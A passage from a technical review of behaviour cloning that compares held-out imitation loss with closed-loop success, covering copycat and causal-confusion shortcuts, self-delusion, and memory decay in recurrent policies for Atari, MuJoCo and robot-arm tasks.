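Allowing for timing may account for part of the improvement. Another possible explanation is that arms move less during critical phases, which makes errors there look small. To check this, Huang and colleagues adjusted the ordinary error for movement size, and the overall correlation improved only slightly.

For a cloned DQN, a researcher could use the expert's Q-values to identify the critical frames automatically. The loss on each held-out frame would be weighted by the difference in Q-value between the best and second-best actions, so near-ties would add little to the total. None of these studies tried this, and the weighted loss would still measure errors only in situations that the expert reached.

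### Failures that the recordings leave out

The most common failure in Cowling was that the arm never moved. This happened in 96% of trials for one policy type, Diffusion Policy, and 47% for another, SmolVLA. The person in the recordings always started moving eventually, so the held-out data could not show that a policy would stay still forever. The recordings also began with a short pause, when staying still was the correct action.

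Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out action error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. At 200 demonstrations, ranking five types of policy by error almost reversed their ranking by success. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Cowling averaged the error over 24 to 100 future steps, depending on the policy, and errors are larger for steps further into the future. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were scored over the same 50 steps, and SmolVLA had the lower error (4.98 versus 5.11) and the lower success rate (38% versus 73%). When Cowling counted only trials in which the arm moved, SmolVLA's success rate was 71% and π0.5's was 73%.

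Removing the initial pause from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, although its held-out results got slightly worse. The room was also darker during the tests than in the recordings, which made the arm less likely to start.

An Atari clone could fail in the same way. If an expert in Seaquest always surfaces with plenty of oxygen left, the held-out recordings contain no frames in which oxygen is nearly gone. A clone that stays underwater longer would reach such frames, but its held-out loss would not measure whether it surfaces in time.

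Park and Levine trained policies on the same information but multiplied some of the inputs by different constants. The policies had almost identical losses and action errors, but their success rates differed widely. Park and Levine then measured how much each policy's actions differed from the demonstrator program's in the states that the policy itself reached. This error correlated better with success than the error on held-out recordings did.

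### Choosing a checkpoint

The held-out loss is good for detecting a broken training run, and usually for showing that a much larger training effort has improved the policy. Cowling recommends the held-out action error for deciding when to stop training, but not for choosing between seeds, fully trained checkpoints or types of policy.

In Atari and MuJoCo, test episodes are cheap enough to choose by return:

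1. Lower the learning rate to zero at the end of each run, or average the weights, so that the last few random updates do not decide the comparison.
2. Let each candidate play the same number of unperturbed episodes and select the one with the highest mean return.
3. Measure the selected network's return again on new episodes, because its first score is probably too high by luck.

Ten episodes per candidate are usually too few for the second step. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 0.20, the difference between two candidates' means has a standard error of 0.09 with ten episodes each and 0.02 with 200. A true difference of 0.05 would be hard to detect with ten episodes and fairly clear with 200.

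Choosing a network by its return requires running it in the environment, so the method is no longer purely offline. On a real robot, where each trial takes minutes and someone has to reset the scene, a researcher may be able to test only a few candidates. In that case, the final averaged network from each run is a safer choice than the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

Tumma and colleagues chose between learning rates that differed by up to a factor of ten. If the rate stayed constant during training, a higher one would have left more randomness in the final weights, so two networks with nearly equal losses could have had quite different returns, especially in HalfCheetah. This might explain some of the irregular variation in their HalfCheetah scores across sparsity levels. Testing several neighbouring checkpoints from each run, with and without averaging, would show how much of that variation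 came from the architecture.

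## Shortcuts learned from past actions and observations

When Park and Levine gave their robot-arm policies a history of past states, the loss fell but the policies succeeded less often. One possible reason is that past observations reveal the expert's previous action, and experts often repeat an action for many steps. A network can then predict most of the actions in a recording by working out the previous action and repeating it.

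Suppose an expert in Seaquest repeats its previous action on 90% of frames. A clone that only copies the last action matches the expert on 90% of the frames in a held-out recording, although it is wrong every time the expert changes its action. A second clone ignores the past and predicts the expert's action from the current screen. It is right on 85% of frames, whether or not the expert is changing its action, but it ranks below the first clone in the offline test.

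In closed loop, the copier repeats its own last action instead of the expert's. If it starts by moving left, it keeps moving left until the submarine is destroyed. If it samples its actions and gives the last one a probability of 90%, it changes course on about one frame in ten, but at moments unrelated to the sharks. The second clone still responds correctly to most of what is on the screen. Measuring accuracy only on frames where the expert changes its action would show the difference, because the copier would score 0% and the second clone 85%.

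A recurrent network can learn this shortcut without receiving the last action as an input, because it can infer the action from successive frames. For example, two frames may show that the submarine has moved left, and the hidden state can retain that information. The movement results from the expert's action in training, but from the clone's own action in closed loop.

### Causal confusion

Copying the last action is one case of a problem that de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. A clone may base its actions on something that accompanies the expert's choice but does not cause it. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can achieve low loss by predicting braking from the light. When the clone drives, it fails to brake for pedestrians because the light comes on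 only after it has braked.

They tested the effect in five tasks by comparing clones that were shown the previous action with clones that were not. Both sets had the same networks and demonstrations. The tasks were MountainCar (a weak car has to rock its way up a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, they printed a number for the previous action on the image. The expert was a DQN only in MountainCar, and the Atari experts were PPO agents.

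All the clones had almost no error on held-out recordings. With enough demonstrations, the clones that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's return. Those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, printing the previous action in the input lowered both the validation loss and the score.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in a driving simulator with two clones, only one of which received the car's recent path. That clone had a lower held-out error (0.834 against 0.989), but it drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

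Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs cause the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, and the previous action carried 0.65. After accounting for the previous state and action, all three carried less than 0.03 bits. The previous state and action determine the current state almost completely, so the current state adds almost no information that a statistical test could detect.

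Their remedy was to train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, by switching inputs off at random and indicating which ones were off. They then ran this clone in the environment with different subsets and estimated how each input affected the return. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In Atari, they first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The method then restored the scores in Pong and UpNDown to the level of clones that used the same compression but did not see the printed action. Choosing the subset by the expert's answers instead of the return did not work in Atari, which they attribute to agreement with the expert being an imperfect guide to reward.

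In a simulator, the experimenter can also choose where the expert starts. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this to find misleading inputs without running the clone, in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. They keep an input only if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to the expert's actions soon afterwards. They prove that this never removes a true cause under certain assumptions, but they tested it only on two small control tasks.

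### Copycat policies in six robot tasks

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, looked for copying in clones that received only past observations, without an artificial cue such as a printed number. They used HalfCheetah and five other simulated robots. The expert had full information, but the clones' observations left out velocities, so a clone needed at least two observations to know how the robot was moving. The table gives mean returns over five training runs, and its fifth column shows the effect of their remedy.

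| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Recurrent network | Two observations with remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 830 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | −311 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 190 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 315 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 367 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −75 | −54 | −10 |

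Adding a second observation lowered the held-out loss (from 0.12 to 0.03 in HalfCheetah) and raised the return in five of the six tasks. Wen and colleagues attribute the lower return in Humanoid to copying, but the drop of 22 is well within the variation between runs. History therefore helped overall, though most clones still performed far below the expert. The recurrent network performed about as well as the network with two stacked observations in HalfCheetah and Hopper, and worse in the other four tasks.

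One test for copying used a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, since a copycat's actions should be easier to predict than the expert's. In HalfCheetah, the network's mean squared error was 0.098 for the expert and 0.030 for the clone with two observations. In Humanoid, it was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. The more predictable a clone's actions were relative to the expert's, the lower its return tended to be. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move. The correlation between predictability and low return doesn't prove that copying caused the failures, because a robot stuck for another reason may also produce monotonous actions.

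The remedy provides stronger evidence because it removes the shortcut without changing the task. The clone has an encoder, which turns the observations into a feature vector e_t, and a decoder, which turns e_t into an action. During training, a third network, the adversary, learns to reconstruct the expert's previous action, a_{t−1}, from e_t, while the encoder learns to make this reconstruction difficult.

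Removing everything about a_{t−1} would go too far, since the previous action and the correct next action, a_t, have much in common. The adversary therefore receives a_t as well. Any information in e_t that is also in a_t no longer helps the adversary, so the encoder has no reason to remove it. The encoder and decoder minimise

L(F(e_t), a_t) − α L(D(e_t, a_t), a_{t−1}) + λ × (information in e_t)

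where F is the decoder, D is the adversary, L is the squared error, and α and λ are fixed weights. The last term penalises the encoder for passing on more information than the decoder needs.

In Hopper, the remedy raised the return from 293 to 1,086, although the held-out loss also rose, from 0.0049 to 0.0087. A separate network could reconstruct the previous action from the ordinary clone's features with an error of only 0.0004. When Wen and colleagues trained the clone with the adversary but without the information penalty, the error was 0.006, about the same as when the network was given only the current action. The adversary was not necessary in HalfCheetah, where the information penalty alone gave a return of 1,260.

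These robots received short lists of numbers as observations. Wen and colleagues had not yet obtained a significant improvement with image inputs, so the method may not help cloned Atari policies.

### Cloned Atari players

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, tested clones of DQN agents in 27 Atari games. The demonstrations were the last 20 or 50 episodes of each game in DQN Replay, a public dataset. Those DQNs were still training when they were recorded, whereas Tumma and colleagues recorded experts with fixed weights. The clones had no recurrent memory and received a single greyscale frame, with or without the previous action printed on it.

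Printing the action lowered the ordinary clones' mean score from 82% to 73%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. The score fell in 18 of the 27 games, including Seaquest (from 528 to 454) and Alien (from 987 to 954), and rose in eight. In Pong, validation accuracy did not track the score, so it did not help in choosing a clone.

The effect was larger for clones trained on human play. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,160 minutes of human play in 15 games. The printed action lowered the ordinary clones' scores in all 15, including Seaquest (from 506 to 406) and Alien (from 1,395 to 1,002). In the 14 games that the DQN study also used, the average drop was 29% with human demonstrations and 8% with DQN demonstrations.

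A likely explanation is that people hold the joystick in one position for longer. A DQN may switch back and forth between nearly tied actions, so its last action predicts the next one less well. The two studies also used different amounts of data and different training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Clones of DQNs scored lower with a longer history. In eight of the games with the printed action, the ordinary clones' mean score fell from 71% with one frame to 62% with four. In Seaquest, the score fell from 454 to 353. The four frames also give the clone a longer series of printed actions, so the extra game images may not be the cause of the drop.

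Park, Seo and colleagues propose OREO, a method that pushes the clone to use the whole screen. They first train a network to compress each image into a grid of codes from a list of 512. Parts of the image that look alike, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. While the clone trains, OREO drops each code with a probability of 0.5 and blanks out the clone's features wherever a dropped code appears. The printed number is therefore often missing, so the clone cannot depend on it alone.

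OREO raised the mean score from 73% to 106% with the printed action and from 82% to 115% without it. The gain was 33 points in both cases, but it should have been much larger with the printed action if OREO worked mainly by suppressing it. Park, Seo and colleagues argue that ordinary Atari images also contain misleading cues. In Pong, clones trained with the score display visible played badly even when it was visible in the test, while clones trained with it covered played well whether or not it was visible. Another possible explanation for OREO's gains is that it reduces overfitting.

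Banayeeanzade and colleagues' remedy, GABRIL, uses eye tracking to record where the players looked. It adds a term to the loss that penalises the clone when the active regions of its last convolutional layer differ from the regions the player looked at. On average, this improved on ordinary cloning by 13% in the normal games and by 27% in those with the printed action, where the Seaquest score rose from 406 to 568. The larger gain with the printed action suggests that GABRIL reduces reliance on that cue. However, they point out that it was not designed to stop copying from past frames. It also needs gaze data, which a DQN cannot provide.

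OREO's effect also seems to depend on the source of the demonstrations. In normal Seaquest, it raised the score from 528 to 921 with DQN demonstrations but lowered it from 506 to 464 with human ones.

### Self-delusion

The clones discussed so far could in principle have found the right action from their inputs. A different problem arises when the expert knows something the clone can't observe. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that each box is equally likely to be opened, and that whichever box is opened contains the prize.

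If the model now has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The prediction would be correct if the expert had chosen the box. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

In a longer task, let θ stand for what the expert knows. After a series of actions a_t and observations o_t, the probability that a model trained on the recordings implicitly assigns to each θ is

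P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(a_t | θ) P(o_t | θ, a_t)

The correct formula includes the factor P(a_t | θ) if the expert chose a_t, because the expert's choices reveal what it knows about θ. If the model chose a_t without knowing θ, the action provides no evidence about θ, so the correct formula omits the factor.

Their second example has five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model trained on recordings of this expert pulls lever 3 and gets nothing, the probability that lever 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. With the extra factor for the action, it rises to 33%, so the model becomes more likely to pull lever 3 again. In one simulation, the model pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although lever 1 was the best.

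Whether a model gets stuck depends on the relative strength of the evidence from actions and from payouts. In this example, each time the model pulls a wrong lever, the action multiplies the odds that it is the best lever, relative to any other, by 6, while the payout typically divides them by only 1.7. If the expert had pulled the best lever just 25% of the time and the others equally often, the action would multiply the odds by 1.3, so they would typically fall after each wrong pull.

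Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found a sharp boundary of this kind in a similar task. On one side, a model that used the recordings' formula matched the expert after 2,000 rounds, while on the other it repeated its first choice indefinitely and was right only one time in five. Models that did not treat their own actions as evidence, which training with queries to the expert teaches them to do, succeeded whenever the feedback contained any information. In several simulated control tasks with hidden information, clones trained only on recordings did worse with access to history than without it.

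Self-delusion should matter much less for a cloned DQN, though this is an inference from how a DQN works rather than a measured result. A standard DQN chooses its action from the stacked frames alone, so if the clone receives the same frames, x_t, the expert's action depends on nothing hidden from the clone. The factor P(a_t | θ, x_t) is then the same for every θ and cancels out of the formula. Ortega and colleagues also expect the effect to be negligible when the observations are informative enough about what the expert knew.

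The DQN may still have slightly more information than the clone at the start of an episode, for example if it received four frames and the clone receives three, but a recurrent clone can store earlier frames and make up the difference within a step or two. Copying the previous action is a more plausible problem for these clones because it doesn't require the expert to have hidden information. It only requires that the expert's actions persist over time and that the last action is easier to learn from than the rest of the screen.

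### When the imitator needs history

Removing the history prevents copying, but some tasks are impossible without it. *Chronos* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, gives the condition formally. Let h and h′ be two histories that end in the same observation, and let π* be the expert's policy. The clone needs memory if there are such histories with

π*(h) ≠ π*(h′)

For example, a robot arm that has to press a button twice may look the same before and after the first press. If the two situations are equally common and need different actions, a clone without memory is wrong in at least half of these cases, however much data it is trained on. A fixed window of recent observations solves the problem only if it includes the first press.

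Past observations can help a clone, as in HalfCheetah without velocities, where adding a second observation raised the return from −38 to 820. If the expert uses information the clone can't observe, the clone can only infer it from history, but a clone trained only on recorded trajectories may then get stuck repeating its own early guesses.

The experts in the Atari experiments needed only a few frames. Tumma and colleagues, who ran the experiments, argue that LSTMs and GRUs may therefore pick up accidental long-range patterns, and that a network with a shorter memory has an advantage. The unperturbed returns provide little support for this argument. LSTMs are built to remember longer than CfCs, but they had a higher average return in Seaquest. All four ordinary recurrent networks also outscored the memoryless network in Seaquest and HalfCheetah, so any harm from copying was smaller than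 the benefit of the recurrent module.

A shorter memory would not prevent copying, because Wen and colleagues' clones showed signs of it with only two observations. Tumma and colleagues do not report how often their clones repeated actions. Counting how often the expert and each clone change action in their own rollouts would be an easy first test of whether copying contributed to the larger shortfalls, such as the GRU's in Alien.

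## How errors persist in the hidden state

A blurred frame can affect a memoryless clone's game only by changing its action at that step. In a recurrent clone, the blur also changes the hidden state, so later actions can be wrong even if the submarine is exactly where the expert would have put it.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, showed that errors persist in agents trained by reinforcement learning on Atari-like games. When they added noise to a single frame in a recorded trajectory, the agent's preferred action could still change long afterwards. In another test, they shuffled only the first few observations, and the agents' later choices still changed. Because every frame in that test was an ordinary one, the effect could come only from memory.

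### How fast a disturbance fades

The Jacobian J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} describes how a small change in one hidden state affects the next. For a network with 64 hidden units it is a 64 × 64 matrix, and each entry gives the change in one number of h_t per unit of change in one number of h_{t−1}. Over several steps the Jacobians multiply:

G_t = J_k J_{k−1} … J_{k−t+1}

A small disturbance e in the hidden state at step k − t becomes approximately G_t e at step k, if the observations in between stay the same. The memory horizon is the number of steps G_t takes to become negligible.

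In a linear network with a single unit, h_t = w h_{t−1} + x_t, the Jacobian is always w, so a disturbance shrinks to wᵗ times its original size after t steps. The last column converts steps to seconds of Atari play, at 15 actions per second.

| w | Left after 20 steps | Steps until under 1% is left | Time in Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about a millionth | 7 | 0.5 s |
| 0.9 | 12% | 44 | 2.9 s |
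| 0.99 | 82% | 459 | 31 s |

The same factor applies to useful information. If the effect of a blurred frame on the hidden state fades within half a second, so does the effect of a diver that has left the screen, unless the network learns to treat the two differently.

### Why the spectral radius is only a proxy

For a plain recurrent network the Jacobian is

J_t = diag(1 − h_t²) W_rec

where diag(1 − h_t²) is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the tanh. Without these slopes, G_t would be W_rec multiplied by itself t times. Its size would eventually change by a factor of ρ per step, where ρ is the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of W_rec. Researchers therefore often use ρ as a measure of memory. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) show that it works exactly for one kind of linear network with a diagonal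 recurrent matrix. If two copies start from different hidden states and receive the same inputs, the difference after t steps is at most ρᵗ times the original one.

In other networks, a disturbance can grow before it shrinks. Take a linear network with two units and the recurrent matrix

W = [0.5 4; 0 0.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its spectral radius is 0.5. A disturbance of 0.01 in the second unit becomes 0.04 in the first unit after one step. After four steps it is still 0.02, although 0.5⁴ would predict 0.0006. A spectral norm below 1 does rule out such growth in a plain recurrent network, because no disturbance can then get larger in any single step. Tumma and colleagues' full recurrent matrices start training with a spectral norm of exactly 1, so at first all the shrinking comes from the tanh.

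The tanh can also make memory much shorter than the spectral radius suggests. With one unit, a weight of 1.2 and no input, the hidden state settles at about 0.66. The slope of the tanh there is 0.57, so each step multiplies a disturbance by 1.2 × 0.57 = 0.68, rather than by the spectral radius of 1.2, which would make it grow. Less than 0.1% of the disturbance is left after 20 steps.

Neither the spectral radius nor the Jacobian describes large disturbances. Wang, He and Jin construct a small gated recurrent unit (GRU) in which one number of the hidden state follows

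w_t = ½ w_{t−1} + ½ tanh(2 w_{t−1})

whatever the inputs are. It can stay at 0.96 indefinitely, and small disturbances around that value die out. But if a disturbance pushes it below zero, it settles at −0.96 and never returns. A recurrent policy with a unit like this could recover from many slightly noisy frames and then change its behavior permanently after one very unusual frame.

### Memory in the Seaquest clones

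Tumma and colleagues measured the spectral radius and the decay of G_t in their trained Seaquest networks. For CfCs and LSTMs, which have several recurrent matrices, they averaged the spectral radius over the matrices. They measured the size of G_t by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They plotted the logarithm of this norm against t and shifted every curve to start at zero, to compare only the rates of decay.

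The networks ranked in the same order on both measures. CfCs had much smaller spectral radii than LSTMs, and the influence of earlier hidden states faded much faster in them. It also tended to fade fast in plain recurrent networks. In LSTMs, fixing a larger share of the recurrent weights at zero made it fade faster. The results are curves that don't give the number of steps the influence lasted, so they don't show whether an ordinary LSTM's memory of a frame lasted one second or ten.

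The size of the difference is also uncertain. An LSTM carries two vectors forward, the hidden state h and the cell c, and a complete Jacobian has to include both. The formula in Tumma and colleagues' appendix covers only h, and its approximation of the path through the cell multiplies by the output gate at every step. If the forget gate is 0.95 and the output gate is 0.5, the cell keeps 36% of a disturbance after 20 steps, but the formula gives less than a millionth for this path. The printed formulas for the plain network and the CfC also contain mistakes, such as a tanh slope computed from h_{t−1} instead of h_t. Tumma and colleagues do not say whether they used these formulas for their measurements. In a replication, automatic differentiation on everything the network carries forward would avoid these problems.

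Tumma and colleagues use the measurements to explain the effect of sparsity on normal, unperturbed play. These are the expert-normalised returns of the full-rank networks in Seaquest, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.08:

| Share of recurrent weights fixed at zero | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CfC | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

They argue that an LSTM's memory is too long for the game, so sparsity helps by shortening it, while a CfC's memory is already short, so sparsity only removes useful weights. The CfC scores fit this explanation. The LSTM scores fit it less well. If long memory were harming the LSTM, shortening it should raise the score, but apart from one score of 0.98 the LSTM stayed at 0.90. The benefit of a shorter memory may have offset the harm from losing weights, but these scores can't separate the two effects.

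### When a short memory is enough

Tumma and colleagues argue that memory should be short because a network can only pick up accidental patterns from frames the DQN did not need.

Wang, He and colleagues provide some evidence for this cost. They built each of their ten games in two versions, one showing the full state and one hiding part of it. They define the memory bias as

bias = (return with a memory module) − (return without one)

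measured on the fully visible version, where memory is unnecessary. The average was negative for all the types of memory they tested. The agents also used their memory when they had no reason to. In fully visible games, observations from the first two thirds of an episode still had a significant effect on the Q-values at the end.

The benefit of a good memory can mask its bias. Two architectures had almost the same return in the partly hidden games, 0.469 and 0.471. One lost 0.090 less when information was hidden, but its memory bias was worse by 0.091, so the two differences almost cancelled out.

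The same subtraction gives a different result for Tumma and colleagues' clones. If their stacked frames show everything relevant in Seaquest, the memory bias is 0.97 − 0.77 = +0.20 for the CfC and +0.13 for the LSTM. The recurrent module therefore helped, but possibly not through memory, since it also adds a layer and thousands of weights.

*Tiny Recursive Policy* (Aktas and Oztireli, 2026) shows that a recurrent module can help a clone even when the clone does not use its memory during play. The policy controls simulated robot arms and passes a state from each prediction to the next. Aktas and Oztireli tested the trained policy both with this state carried forward and with it reset before every prediction. They also trained a version that never carried a state forward. The scores are success rates, except for LIBERO-Mem, where they are the share of subgoals completed.

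| Tasks | Normal | State reset before every prediction | Trained without a carried state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.943 | 0.941 | 0.742 |
| LIBERO-Long | 0.919 | 0.578 | 0.783 |
| LIBERO-Mem | 0.597 | 0.347 | 0.216 |

In the 45 MetaWorld tasks, resetting the hidden state made almost no difference, but the policy trained without that state was much worse. Aktas and Oztireli suggest that carrying the state forward gives the network a better starting point for its computations during training. The CfC's lead over the memoryless network in Seaquest could have a similar cause, and resetting the CfC's hidden state during play would test this.

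On the longer tasks in LIBERO-Long, the policy did worse after its carried state was reset than the policy that had never had one, so it had come to depend on its memory. In LIBERO-Mem, similar camera images require different actions depending on what the robot has already done, such as when it must handle the same object several times. Resetting the carried state on these tasks reduced the score by 42%.

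Some tasks need information from hundreds of steps earlier. Wang, He and Jin gave reinforcement learning agents a recurrent network with fixed random weights and trained only the rest of the agent. These agents could still recall information over hundreds of steps. A disturbance to the hidden state that shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per step still has 5% of its size after 300 steps, but at 0.9 only about two parts in 10¹⁴ remain. A network with the faster decay would fail a task that needs such long memory, however well it copied the expert on other steps.

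Tumma and colleagues' claim is thus plausible for Seaquest, where the screen shows the remaining oxygen and the divers on board, but it does not extend to closed-loop control in general.

### Short training windows and long episodes

A clone trained on 50-step windows, each starting from a hidden state of zeros, never carries its hidden state for more than 50 steps in training. If it then plays a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode without resetting that state, 95% of the steps come after the 50-step limit. The hidden state may then have values that never occurred in training, even while the robot runs exactly as the expert did.

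Whether this happens depends on the memory horizon. If the starting state's influence fades within 20 steps, the hidden states at steps 50 and 900 come from much the same distribution. But an LSTM cell can keep growing for much longer. With a forget gate of 0.999 and 0.01 added at each step, it reaches 0.49 at the end of a 50-step training window and 6.3 after 1,000 steps. The later layers never received a value close to 6.3 in training. A CfC is less exposed to this because each value in its hidden state is a blend of two tanh outputs, so it stays between −1 and 1.

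Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, found a similar problem in language models. Their "unexplored states hypothesis" is that recurrent models fail on long sequences if training covered only some of the states they would reach if run indefinitely. To test it, they gave Mamba-2, a recurrent language model, extra training with different initial states. The two best methods started sequences from states that the model had reached at the end of other text or at the end of the preceding section. After 100 training steps, models of every size they tested worked on sequences of 32,000 tokens. This suggests that the models already had the capacity for long sequences but had not been trained on enough of the states that occur in them.

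In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019) examined the choice of starting hidden state for Atari agents. Their agent, R2D2, is a DQN with an LSTM that trains on short sequences from a replay memory. Instead of setting the LSTM's hidden state to zeros at the start of each sequence, training can use a hidden state stored with the sequence. But the network's weights keep changing, so a stored state may differ from the one the current network would compute. Kapturowski and colleagues call this recurrent state staleness.

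Their other method, burn-in, runs the network on the first part of each sequence only to build up a hidden state, and computes the loss on the remaining steps. The burn-in length needed depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. If the error in that state is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, 44 steps remove 99% of it. A network that retains information for hundreds of steps would need a burn-in of similar length.

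In behaviour cloning the recordings don't change, so carrying the hidden state from window to window is a simpler solution. Similarly, in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026), an agent that starts a simulated rollout in the middle of a recorded episode receives the recorded history up to that point.

Training can carry the state forward without backpropagating errors through the whole episode. Aktas and Oztireli's policy carries its state between predictions during training but stops the gradient at each one. When they let the gradient pass back through several predictions, the LIBERO-Mem score fell from 0.597 to 0.441, and longer spans lowered it further, to 0.326. Their network refines its state many times within each prediction, so the result may not hold for an LSTM or a CfC. Still, it shows that a policy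 can learn to use a long-lasting state from short training segments, provided the state is realistic.

An open-loop test can reveal a window mismatch. The tester runs the clone through complete held-out episodes without resetting its hidden state and plots the loss at each step. If the loss rises soon after the step count passes the training window's length, that suggests the hidden states are unfamiliar. Covariate shift can't cause the rise, because every observation comes from the expert. Later parts of a game may be harder to predict, so the tester also compares this curve with the loss on the same steps when the hidden state is reset 50 steps before each one.

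### Recovery in closed loop

The product G_t assumes that the observations stay the same. In closed loop, a disturbance in the hidden state changes the action, which changes the next observation and then the hidden state again. Let u be the deviation in a one-number hidden state and x the deviation in the robot's position:

u_{t+1} = 0.5 u_t + 0.3 x_t
x_{t+1} = 0.3 u_t + 0.9 x_t

In isolation, the hidden state loses half of its deviation at each step and the robot loses a tenth. When the two are coupled, their deviations eventually grow by 6% per step. If the policy's response instead pushes the robot back towards its path, so that the second 0.3 becomes −0.3, the deviations shrink by about 26% per step on average. A short memory horizon in open loop therefore does not guarantee recovery in the game.

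In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured recovery in the combined system of policy and environment. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba networks by reinforcement learning or an evolutionary method. The tasks were mazes and Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with generated levels. Each policy played the same level repeatedly and kept its hidden state between episodes. After some practice, the hidden state settled into a closed loop that it repeated in every episode.

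To measure stability, they ran pairs of rollouts that differed by a tiny disturbance and tracked the distance δ between them. Their indicator is essentially

λ = (1/K) ln(δ_K/δ_0)

with K = 1,000 steps. A negative λ means the rollouts moved back together. It was mostly negative for trained policies and positive for random networks. The indicator depends only on the first and last distances, though, so a policy can have a negative λ and still go badly wrong in between. In Seaquest, 1,000 steps is more than a minute, which is enough time to lose a submarine.

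When Li and colleagues added random noise directly to the hidden state, most policies quickly returned to their loop. They highlight two exceptions, the Procgen games Bossfight and Bigfish, where recovery took much longer on some levels. They attribute this to moving enemies and other objects outside the player's control, which keep the observations from repeating regularly. Seaquest and Alien also have moving enemies, so slow recovery seems more likely there than in a maze. HalfCheetah's regular gait is closer to the cases where recovery was fast.

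They also found that an unstable policy can look stable when it is fed recorded observations. They started networks from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed them the same loop of recorded observations. Many settled into a stable loop, but only some of these loops produced the actions that had led to the recorded observations. In the others, the hidden state was stable only because the recording kept supplying observations that the policy's own actions would not have produced.

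A clone can learn to tolerate a wrong hidden state. Aktas and Oztireli trained a second version of their policy to predict the expert's actions both from its normal state c and from a noisy one:

c̃ = (1 − λ)c + λε

Here ε is random noise and λ sets its strength. In LIBERO-Long, this version kept a success rate of 0.863 when the state was reset before every prediction, compared with 0.578 for the ordinary version. When the cameras were blanked out for 32 steps in the middle of an episode, the rates were 0.674 and 0.438. But in LIBERO-Mem, where memory matters most, the noise lowered the score under normal conditions from 0.597 to 0.480. Training a policy to depend less on its memory makes it more robust but worse at tasks that need the memory.

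### Tests on a trained clone

Tumma and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states of their clones. Anyone with a saved network and a simulator could do so without retraining:

- Reset the hidden state every N steps and plot the return against N. If the return is the same at N = 5 as without resets, the clone does not need older information. A state of zeros in mid-game may itself be unfamiliar, so a second version should rebuild the state from the last N observations instead.
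- Freeze the hidden state for a short period, so that the clone chooses each action from the current frame and the same old state. A large drop in return means that it needs continual updates, for instance to follow moving objects.
- Add noise to the hidden state once, leave the observations alone, and count the steps until the clone's actions match those of an undisturbed copy.

For the last test, the two copies should use the same random numbers and always take their most probable action. Otherwise they would diverge even without a disturbance.

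The direction of the disturbance matters too. Li and colleagues transplanted hidden states from practised agents into agents that had just started a level. The new agents found the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250, even when all but a few directions of the transplanted state were randomised. Randomising just those few directions removed the advantage. Noise spread evenly over 64 units may therefore miss the directions that matter most, so the test is worth repeating with the difference between the hidden states after a clean and a blurred frame as the disturbance.

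A further experiment separates the two ways in which a bad frame can do harm. Atari emulators and MuJoCo can both save and restore the complete state of the environment, which makes it possible to mix two rollouts:

1. Start two copies of the clone from the same saved moment, and give one of them a single blurred frame.
2. Some steps later, when both are receiving clean frames again, save the hidden state and the environment state of each.
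3. Continue from the undisturbed environment with the disturbed hidden state. Any loss in return comes from memory.
4. Continue from the disturbed environment with the undisturbed hidden state. Any loss now comes from the changed position in the game.

For an LSTM, the tester has to swap both the cell state and the hidden state. Over a few hundred saved moments, an architecture with a short memory should lose less in step 3 than one with a long memory. A short memory doesn't help in step 4, because the submarine or robot is already in the wrong place.

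## Architecture, rank and sparsity under perturbed observations

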